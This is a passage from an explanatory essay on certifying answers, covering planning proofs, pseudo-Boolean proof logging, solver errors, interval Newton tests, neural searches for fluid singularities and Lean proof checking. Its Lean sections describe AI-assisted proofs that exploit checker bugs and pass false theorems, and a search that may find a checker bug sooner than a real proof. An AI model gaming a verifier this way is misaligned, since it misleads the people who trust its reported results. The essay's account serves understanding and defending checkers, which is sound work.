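A* combines these invariants with its own list of closed states. Every action from a closed state leads either to another closed state or to an open one covered by the heuristic, so the combined invariant is also preserved. The check doesn't depend on A* being correct or the heuristic being reliable. If an overestimate made A* miss a cheaper plan, at least one of the required statements would be false, and the checker would reject the proof of that statement.

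One heuristic that Dold and colleagues cover is the pattern database. It ignores all but a few facts, solves the simplified task from every possible state and stores the remaining costs in a table. If d is the stored cost for a state, the invariant requires the cost so far to be at least B − d, so B − d is a potential. The inductivity proof checks the simplified actions the same way we checked the roads. Since the table doesn't change during the search, one inductivity proof and one goal proof are enough for every state.

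The other heuristic, h^max, assumes that facts stay true once achieved and that achieving several facts costs only as much as achieving the most expensive one. Its estimates depend on the state it starts from, so it needs a new invariant and new proofs for every state it evaluates.

A* has to log its reasoning as it searches, but the value of B isn't available until it has found a plan. It therefore uses placeholder variables for statements such as "the cost is at least B − 7" and adds their definitions at the end. Dold and colleagues argue that logging multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant if the heuristics are suitably implemented. They did not measure this constant, which could be 2 or 50.

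*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that the certificate format is sound. It also proves that a completed A* run with either heuristic yields a valid certificate, but it leaves out claims about proof length. Language models wrote the formal proofs, with little human intervention in the later parts.

### Proofs that can add

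The planner writes these proofs for VeriPB, a checker for *pseudo-Boolean* constraints. Such a constraint requires a weighted sum of true-or-false variables, counted as 1 or 0, to reach some threshold. The clause "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1. A cost stored in binary digits c0, c1 and c2 is at least 5 if

c0 + 2·c1 + 4·c2 ≥ 5.

DRAT proofs work with clauses, so arithmetic like this first has to be broken down into many small logical steps. VeriPB can add constraints, multiply them by whole numbers, and divide them and round up. For example, suppose at least one of each pair among x, y and z must be true:

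- x + y ≥ 1
- y + z ≥ 1
- x + z ≥ 1

Adding the three gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. VeriPB also accepts RUP steps, and it lets a proof introduce a new variable that represents whether a constraint holds. A* uses such variables to build its invariant piece by piece.

*Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes CakePB, a formally verified backend for VeriPB. Users can also turn VeriPB certificates into Lean theorems with *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026). For planning, users also have to trust the program that checks the plan and its cost, and the one that translates the task into constraints. The verifier has to check that this translation matches the original task.

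### Errors in commercial and exact solvers

Measurements are available for other optimisation methods that use VeriPB. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) studies solvers that split an optimisation problem between two programs. One program finds conditions on which costs any solution must include, and the other finds the lowest-cost way to meet those conditions.

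Suppose expenses x, y and z cost 2, 3 and 4, and the first program has shown that every solution includes x or y and also includes y or z. The cheapest way to meet both conditions is y alone, so every solution costs at least 3. If a full solution includes only y, it is optimal. Otherwise the first program finds another condition and the process repeats.

The second program is usually a commercial integer-programming solver. These solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a factory can produce units only if a switch is on. This can be written as x ≤ 1,000,000·y, where x is the number of units and y must be 1 (on) or 0 (off). A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 may treat y = 0.000001 as 0, which lets the factory produce one unit with the switch off.

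Ihalainen and colleagues used proof logging to find that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported optimality nine times on four problem instances. Such an error can end the search before it finds the best solution. They also found four wrong results from a version of the open-source solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic, which prevents rounding errors but not other bugs.

Their best certifying solver still uses Gurobi for most of the search. When Gurobi's result would complete the proof of optimality, RoundingSat, a slower solver that can log its reasoning, solves that step again. Wrong answers earlier in the search don't matter, because the proof doesn't depend on them.

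Logging added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but at least doubled it for one problem in ten. Checking took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving. The solver finished 741 problems with logging on, and VeriPB checked 712 of the proofs within the limit of ten hours per proof.

The 10.7% leaves out the effect of switching to a method that can produce proofs. With Gurobi alone and no proofs, the solver finished 951 of the 1,786 problems within an hour. The certifying version finished 746, about a fifth fewer, even with logging switched off. On this test, giving up some of Gurobi's speed reduced performance more than writing the proof did.

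Checking may get faster. In *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, Koops, Le Berre and colleagues report logging and checking performance for pseudo-Boolean solvers that is close to that of SAT solving. Ihalainen and colleagues expect their own checking times to fall as similar improvements reach their tools.

MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many clauses as possible when they can't satisfy them all, have the same imbalance. In 2026 researchers added VeriPB-style proof logging to MaxCDCL, the dominant MaxSAT solver based on *branch and bound*. This method splits a problem into cases and discards any case that can't beat the best answer so far. The proof has to justify every discarded case, including those the solver rejected after looking a few steps ahead. Logging added limited overhead, but checking the proofs remained difficult.

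### Exact integer programming

Integer-programming solvers also use branch and bound, but their variables can take any whole-number value, and some can be fractions. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier and gives a bound on the best cost. If the answer sets x to 3.4 when x must be a whole number, the solver splits the problem into one case with x ≤ 3 and another with x ≥ 4. A weighted sum of the constraints can prove the bound in each case. If a case has no solution, the weights that prove this are called Farkas multipliers, which are also used to verify neural networks.

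These weighted sums are valid proofs only if the arithmetic is right. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), floating-point solvers can't guarantee that rounding hasn't affected their results, and can't produce certificates that others can verify. SCIP 10, released in November 2025, is the first version of SCIP that can find exact solutions to problems whose input numbers are all whole numbers or fractions. It can also write a certificate, in a format called VIPR, that records the reasoning behind both the solution's cost and the bound so that separate programs can check it.

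Ihalainen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which exact solving took 8.1 times as long as ordinary solving. In their own experiments, which used a build from before the release of SCIP 10, ordinary SCIP finished 913 problems and the exact version finished 762. SCIP did not write certificates in these runs, so the difference is due only to exact solving.

### A table of best moves

In a board game, a claim about the best move covers the alternatives of both players. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, distinguishes several meanings of "solved", depending on how many positions the claim covers:

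- An *ultra-weak* solution establishes who wins from the start, but may not show how.
- A *weak* solution also gives a strategy from the starting position.
- A *strong* solution gives the result and the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

Hex, a game in which players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board, has an ultra-weak solution. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy to win, because an extra stone never harms its owner. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one. This argument is a complete proof, but it does not identify a winning first move.

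Takizawa adds a *semi-strong* solution, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player always makes the best move. This is enough for a program to play perfectly against a fallible human. Takizawa computed one for 6×6 Othello. An attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after passing four trillion. For Connect Four, the semi-strong solution was about 9,000 times smaller than a published strong one.

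Takizawa distinguishes the *solution artifact*, a table of values and moves that a program can use to play, from the *proof certificate*, the additional information someone else needs to verify the table. How much additional information they need depends on which positions the table covers.

If the game always ends, a table that gives the value of every reachable position needs no further certificate. The checker can compare the value of each final position with the rules, and confirm that every other value equals the best result available from the positions one move later. Together, these local checks prove that the whole table is correct, just as local checks do for potentials.

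A semi-strong table leaves out positions that arise only after both players have made a mistake. Suppose the opponent makes a bad move in Othello, and the table gives a reply that wins by 10 discs. The table covers every move the opponent could make next, so a checker can confirm that this reply guarantees a win by at least 10. But the checker can't always confirm that no other reply would win by 12, because the table may not contain the positions that follow those other replies.

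The proof certificate has to fill this gap. Takizawa allows it to be a larger table that includes the missing positions, another kind of log, or a program that recomputes the missing reasoning. Recomputing comes close to solving the problem again, which McConnell and colleagues did not accept as a certificate. A larger table can avoid most of that work by storing one good reply to each rejected move, so the checker doesn't have to try every reply. If players have ten moves to choose from at each turn and the game lasts another 20 moves, the checker has to follow about 10^10 lines of play instead of 10^20.

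## A neural network that finds an approximate solution, and a proof that one true solution lies nearby

In logic, planning and games, most of the work in proving that an answer is unique is ruling out the others. But for equations over the real numbers, a few lines of arithmetic can sometimes rule out infinitely many candidates at once.

The equation x² − 2 = 0 has exactly one solution between 1 and 2. To certify this, we need the value of f(x) = x² − 2 at one point and bounds on its slope across the interval. At the midpoint, f(1.5) = 0.25. The slope is 2x, which lies between 2 and 4 on [1, 2].

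To get from 0.25 down to zero, we have to move left from 1.5. At a slope of 4 this takes a distance of 0.0625, and at a slope of 2 it takes 0.125. Any solution in the interval must therefore lie in

1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = [1.375, 1.4375].

This smaller interval, the *image*, lies inside [1, 2], which proves there is exactly one solution. A solution exists because the slope limits hold all the way from 1.5 down to 1.375, so f must reach zero or below by 1.375. It is the only one because a function whose slope is always at least 2 can cross zero only once.

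This is the interval Newton test. Newton's method improves a guess by following the slope at that guess, and the interval version allows for every slope the function has on the interval. The test can also rule out a solution. On [1.5, 2], the same calculation gives an image of about [1.395, 1.485], which doesn't overlap the interval, so there is no solution there. If the image overlaps the interval but extends beyond it, the test is inconclusive and a smaller interval may work better.

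With several unknowns, the interval becomes a box and the slope becomes a matrix of derivatives. *Period doubling in the Rossler system* (2007) states the test in this form. If the image lies strictly inside the box, the box contains exactly one solution, and if the two don't overlap, the box contains none.

The certificate consists only of the box. To guard against rounding errors, the checker uses interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting limits can be too loose. For example, if x lies in [1, 2], interval arithmetic computes x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. Loose limits can make the test fail, but the checker remains sound.

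Some unique solutions can't pass the test. The only solution of (x − 1)² = 0 is 1, but the slope there is zero, so the test would have to divide by an interval that contains zero. The slightest change to this equation can remove the solution or split it in two, so no test that tolerates small errors could certify it.

A change of sign proves that a solution exists but, unlike the Newton test, not that it is the only one. Since f is −1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, it must cross zero somewhere in between, but the signs alone don't rule out three crossings. The Miranda test extends this idea to several unknowns by comparing signs on opposite faces of a box. It also proves only existence, as *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) points out.

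### Krawczyk and Newton–Kantorovich

With many unknowns, the Newton test has to invert a matrix whose entries are intervals. In 1969 Krawczyk published a version that avoids this, and in 1977 Moore recognised that it could certify existence and uniqueness, according to *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020). It replaces the inverse with an ordinary matrix C:

K = x − C·f(x) + (I − C·f′(X))·(X − x)

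Here X is the box, x is a point in it, f′(X) encloses every derivative in the box, and I is the identity matrix. For our equation, we can set x to 1.5 and C to 1/3, because the slope at 1.5 is 3:

K = 1.5 − 0.25/3 + (1 − [2, 4]/3)·[−0.5, 0.5] ≈ [1.25, 1.584]

This image is wider than the previous one but still lies inside [1, 2]. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) notes that any matrix may serve as C. A program can therefore compute C with ordinary rounded arithmetic. A bad choice of C can only make the check fail, as with the hints in an LRAT proof.

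*Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) presents the Newton–Kantorovich theorem alongside the interval method. The theorem starts from a single point and uses two numbers. The first is the length of the first Newton step, here 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The second is a bound on how fast the slope can change, divided by the slope at the starting point. Our slope changes at a rate of 2, so this number is 2/3. If the product of the two numbers is at most 1/2, a solution lies nearby.

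In our example the product is 1/18, so the theorem guarantees a solution within 0.0858 of 1.5 and no other solution within about 2.914 of it. Neither bound can be improved, because √2 is 0.0858 away from 1.5 and the equation's other solution, −√2, is 2.914 away.

### Excluding the other boxes

These tests certify uniqueness only within the region tested. To show that x² − 2 = 0 has only one solution between 0 and 10, we also have to rule out solutions in [0, 1] and [2, 10]. This is easy here because x² − 2 is at most −1 on the first interval and at least 2 on the second.

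The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Cutting each unknown's range into ten slices gives ten boxes for one unknown and a million for six. *Central configurations in planar n-body problem with equal masses* (2018) describes this problem in a search for arrangements of up to seven equal masses in which gravity accelerates each body towards the centre of mass in proportion to its distance from that centre. The Krawczyk test was usually useless on boxes wider than about 0.01 in each direction. Covering a domain of width 1 in each of ten unknowns with boxes that small would take 10²⁰ boxes.

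Programs avoid much of this by discarding large regions where the equations are clearly far from zero, but the search still scales poorly as bodies are added. On small enough boxes, the computation the Krawczyk method needs appeared to grow only polynomially with the number of bodies. Certifying that a solution is the only one nearby can therefore take little computation even when certifying that it is the only one anywhere is infeasible.

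### Neural networks that search for singularities

The unknown can also be a function, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) extends the Krawczyk operator to such problems, with an additional condition for uniqueness. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so a proof must also bound the error from whatever the stored function leaves out.

Mathematicians use this approach to study singularities, or blowups, in which a quantity such as a fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time. They first rescale the problem to remove the infinity. For example, 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but multiplying it by 1 − t gives 1 at every earlier moment. Similarly, rescaling space and time around a singularity can turn the flow into a fixed shape, called a self-similar profile. They then search for a smooth function that solves a stationary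 equation.

In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues used physics-informed neural networks for this search. Such a network takes a position and returns the values of the candidate solution there. Training reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the candidate fails to satisfy the equations. The team was looking for unstable singularities, which form only if the starting conditions are exactly right. A simulation that moves forward in time tends to drift away from them, whereas a network can search for the profile directly.

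They studied three systems of equations. The Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equations are a one-dimensional model, the incompressible porous media (IPM) equations describe fluid moving through material such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations are used for atmospheric flows.

| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
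| IPM | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

An earlier network's error for the Boussinesq equations was about 10⁻³, too large for a proof. Wang and colleagues say that computer-assisted proofs currently require an accuracy of 10⁻¹³, which is close to the rounding limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. Only the first two CCF solutions met that standard. Two months later, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reported residuals at the level of rounding error for a wide range of the unstable solutions.

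A small residual doesn't prove that a solution exists. The equation x² + 10⁻⁷ = 0 has no real solution, yet x = 0 leaves a residual of only 10⁻⁷. With one unknown, the Newton–Kantorovich theorem guarantees a nearby solution if the residual times the rate at which the slope changes, divided by the square of the slope, is at most 1/2. If the slope is 0.001 and changes at a rate of 2, the residual can be no larger than 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For fluid equations, the counterpart of a shallow slope is a direction in which the candidate can change a lot while hardly affecting the residual.

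Wang and colleagues measured the residual on a dense grid of points. A proof also has to bound the residual between those points, which interval arithmetic can do.

They also have evidence that they found every solution in the range they searched. The first unstable solution has one direction in which a small disturbance grows, the second has two, and so on, with no number missing. This makes it less likely that they missed a solution, but they have not ruled out the remaining candidates.

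### The singularity proofs of 2026

So far, neural networks seem to have played a small part in finished proofs. The Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity. According to Wang and colleagues, a neural network was the first method to find the self-similar profile of a singularity in these equations inside a cylindrical boundary. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that this singularity occurs, but *Singularity formation in 3D Euler equations with smooth initial data and boundary* explains that their proof starts from an approximate profile they computed with a different numerical method. They showed that this profile is stable, which can be true even if more than one solution lies near it.

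Most of the 2026 breakthroughs took another route. Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, separates proofs based on self-similar profiles from those based on cascades, which build a flow out of infinitely many layers of ever finer swirls, each amplifying the next. The notes put OpenAI's proofs for the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations in the cascade group, along with the Euler proofs by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. (The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity.)

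The proof in OpenAI's manuscript *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* allows an outside force to act on the fluid. It defines this force as the residual of a specially constructed flow, so the flow satisfies the equations automatically. The hard part is constructing a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

Without an outside force, nothing can absorb the residual. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations starts from a numerical approximation. The approximate flow repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao doesn't mention a neural network. The proof has a Lean version, but it also depends on a numerical certificate. Alpöge and Buckmaster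 had not yet released the certificate when the Hindustan Times covered the proof in late November, in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*.

Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*, trained a neural network to find an approximate profile for the unforced Euler equations. They then converted the profile to splines, which are smooth curves made of simple pieces, to get tighter error limits. They report that networks often settle on a trivial solution. A fluid at rest, for instance, has no residual, so the search needs extra constraints to steer it elsewhere. In September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called their candidate promising and numerically stable, but wrote that a rigorous proof of stability was still missing and might take enormous effort.

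### Networks with exactly one fixed point

Researchers can design a network so that the equation it solves always has exactly one solution, instead of testing for uniqueness after a search. This is possible with a deep equilibrium model, which applies the same layer to its own output until the output stops changing. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) calls this final output a *fixed point*, a state z that satisfies z = f(z, u) for the input u.

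A layer can have several fixed points. Take the layer that maps z to tanh(2z), where the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The equation z = tanh(2z) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.957. Applying the layer repeatedly leads to 0.957 from any positive starting number and to −0.957 from any negative one. The network's answer therefore depends on where the iteration starts.

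The simplest remedy is to make the layer a contraction, which means that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed factor below 1. Two different fixed points can't exist, because the layer would have to move them closer while leaving both where they are. Applying the layer repeatedly also leads to the fixed point from any starting state. For z = tanh(wz + u), the layer is a contraction if w lies strictly between −1 and 1. With many units, w becomes a matrix, and it is enough to check that the matrix shrinks every nonzero vector. This check involves only the weights, so a single certificate covers every input, whereas an interval Newton certificate applies to just one equation.

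A network can have a unique fixed point without being a contraction. If w is −5, repeated application can jump back and forth between values near 1 and −1, but there is still only one fixed point, because z − tanh(−5z + u) always increases with z. In this one-unit example, any w below 1 guarantees a single fixed point. Winston and Kolter's monotone equilibrium networks, introduced in 2020, generalise this condition to many units and find the fixed point by methods other than repeated application. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) notes that equilibrium models don't guarantee a unique fixed point in general, and lists more recent designs that do, including subhomogeneous and positive concave networks.

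These constraints all limit what a layer can compute. Repeatedly applying the unconstrained layer tanh(2z) preserves the sign of the starting number, whereas a layer constrained to have one fixed point converges to the same value from every start. Contraction can also be slow. If each step halves the error, four steps reduce it more than tenfold, but if each step removes only 1% of the error, a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps.

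Researchers are still working on these guarantees. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes how contraction theory from control engineering can ensure that a layer's equation has a solution, and suggests applying the theory to other networks and to training algorithms. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) uses continuation, which gradually turns an easy equation into the one to be solved and follows the solution as it changes.

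A unique fixed point can still be the wrong answer. For example, the layer z = 0.5z + u has exactly one fixed point, 2u, whether or not 2u is the correct output for the input u. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025), which covers tasks such as reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, describes an equilibrium network that converged when constrained to be a contraction and one that diverged without the constraint. How the fixed point relates to the solution of the original problem remained an open question.

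## A language model that finds a proof and a small program that checks it

A refutation certifies that a list of constraints has no solution, and an interval Newton test certifies that a box contains exactly one. A proof assistant is more general because it can check a proof of any claim its user can state in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, is the proof assistant used for most of the AI proofs of 2026. By June of that year, its users had formalised more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean (2026).

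A theorem in Lean has a statement and a *proof term*, which is the certificate. Take the claim that exactly one natural number x satisfies x + 3 = 5:

```
theorem only_two :
    ∃ x : Nat, x + 3 = 5 ∧ ∀ y : Nat, y + 3 = 5 → y = x :=
  ⟨2, rfl, fun y h => Nat.add_right_cancel h⟩
```

The second line is the statement that there is a natural number x with x + 3 = 5, and that every natural number y with y + 3 = 5 equals x. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, shortens this to "∃! x, x + 3 = 5".

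The third line is the proof term. It starts with the answer, 2. The word `rfl` proves that 2 is a solution, since Lean can compute 2 + 3 and get 5. The rest proves that none of the infinitely many other numbers is a solution. It is a function that takes any number y and a proof h that y + 3 = 5, and returns a proof that y = 2. It uses a library theorem to cancel the 3 from both sides of y + 3 = 2 + 3.

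The *kernel* is the small program that checks the term. In Lean's logic every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 2 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that every function in the term receives an object of the right type. If h were a proof that y + 3 = 6, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

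The kernel checks a term the same way regardless of where it came from. People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which search for a term, and a language model can write those too. If the model writes a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it and the model can try again. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of a prize problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which two mathematicians had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

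### Eleven days for Fermat's Last Theorem

When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with very little management.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which took a year to repair. The published proof is 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents output about six billion tokens over 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the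 theorem and occasionally suggested priorities.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of statements and shows which still need proofs. An agent can use another agent's statement before anyone has proved it, so many agents can work at once.

The risk is that someone builds on a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that one agent had approved and another objected to about an hour and a half before the end. The lemma's proof cancelled a multiplication where this isn't always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so we can't cancel the doubling and conclude that 1 equals 7. The lemma would have been true if its statement had required certain maps to respect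 addition.

Such a mistake wastes time, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel requires a proof of every lemma and a false lemma has no proof.

Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on were true. Two theorems could therefore rely on each other, and both proofs would pass although neither theorem had a real proof. To rule this out, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. They also ran a second, independently written kernel, which accepted everything.

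A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. The certificate also depends on the version of Lean, and the team had to change 26% of the proof files when they moved from version 4.30 to 4.33. About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and nobody has refereed the code as mathematics. Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London is working on a different kind of formalisation, a library that people can read and reuse, with funding until 2029.

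### From known proofs to new ones

The classification of finite simple groups has a longer proof than Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. Scientific American put the proof's length at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one contributor thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof, but expected AI to manage it fairly soon because the arguments need less machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem.

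AI agents have since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents run by the company Axiom Math turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean.

The Fermat and Stacks projects started from proofs that mathematicians already believed. For a new result, the Lean code may be the only evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean, too much for any person to check. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had run the code through the checker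 and had "full confidence" in the proof.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, but only about 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Three papers are too few to tell whether Lean deserves credit for this. If errors were equally likely in papers with and without code, all three papers would come from the 55% without code about one time in six. The evidence is even weaker if the three shared a single mistake.

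Lean code in the other papers doesn't prove that they are right either. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. An earlier OpenAI release had done well on the simplest of these tests. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined ten results from August 2026 and found no missing steps or added assumptions in the main files.

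### The right proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A human reader has to judge whether that statement means what its author intended.

Small conventions can change what a formal statement means. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 1 − 3 as 0. Someone might try to prove that exactly one natural number satisfies x − 3 = 0, expecting the answer 3. This is false in Lean because 0, 1 and 2 also satisfy the equation. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the kernel accepts the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing.

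Only the final statement and the definitions it uses need this kind of reading, so nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the Fermat proof. The agents used restricted versions of several famous theorems in intermediate steps, and Anthropic warns against citing these as the general results. But the last step derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a narrow definition in an earlier step can't weaken the conclusion.

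Even if the Lean statement is faithful, the accompanying paper may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's written proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up did not correspond to the Lean version. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it may replace a faulty argument with one that works.

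A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs a faithful statement of it and any valid proof, but one who wants to learn the paper's method or reuse one of its lemmas also needs the written argument to be right.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. So no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. As with NP and co-NP, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular paper.

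### Added axioms

A Lean file can declare a new axiom and use it like a theorem. It can also contain the word `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof. The tick marks in Lean's editor don't reveal a `sorry` in an earlier result that the theorem uses. Lean's official guide therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. A normal proof depends on at most three axioms, which are part of Lean's standard logic.

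In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, with tick marks beside it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel evaluate it. The proof then rests on an extra axiom that the compiled code gave the right result.

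The compiled code for one function, which cuts a piece out of a text, was wrong. When asked for a piece starting very far past the end, it returned the whole text, whereas the function's logical definition gives an empty text. The proof used both answers to show that the same piece was empty and not empty. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed the extra axiom.

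### Tampering with the checker

Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file can interfere with what reaches the kernel. Lean's guide distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

This is a sensible default for a search that stops when the checker accepts, because such a search may find a bug in the checker if that is easier than finding a valid proof.

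*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof placed a malformed object, of a kind the kernel assumes can't occur, in the computer's memory. The list of axioms looked normal, and two tools for rechecking proofs accepted the result, but a third tool, comparator, rejected it.

To use comparator, the user writes the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do. It then exports the proof as text and reads it back in outside the sandbox. Hanson's malformed object did not get through this step. Finally, comparator checks that the submission proves the trusted statement and runs the kernel on the proof. Anthropic used comparator on the Fermat proof. The user still has to trust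 the statement file, the sandbox, comparator and the kernel.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 that trust turned out to be misplaced. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had dropped part of a definition without checking it, so a proof could hide an invalid expression in that part. Using comparator did not help because it relied on the same kernel (Lean, 2026).

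The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short version of the false proof. More fixes followed in August, and the release notes in Lean (2026) describe how nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, handled three of the bugs.

| Bug in the official kernel | What went wrong | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Nested definitions (July) | Part of a definition escaped checking | An older version accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
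| Test for statements (August) | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were statements | It accepted the false proof |
| Memory of past comparisons (August) | Earlier comparisons could change the result of a later one | It rejected both false proofs |
| Memory counter (August) | A counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Not affected |

The third bug came from a shortcut in the kernel's test for equality. The test is conservative, so it sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel also stored past successes and combined them. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it accepted that a equals c, even when a direct test would have failed. The result then depended on the order of the tests, and an OpenAI agent found two ways to turn this inconsistency into a contradiction.

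A second kernel helps most when its bugs differ from the first's. Kumar's proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs, and someone had already fixed the one in nanoda a week before the Lean bug became known. But independence is hard to guarantee. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, shared the July bug because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

Proving a kernel correct would remove programming mistakes of this kind. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked this proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it affected that particular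 proof.

Verification used to make a kernel slower. Carneiro (2024) reported in *Lean4Lean* that lean4lean, which was only partly proved correct, took 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

A bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean now comes with both kernels, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs a proof through all of them.

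### Programs that come with proofs

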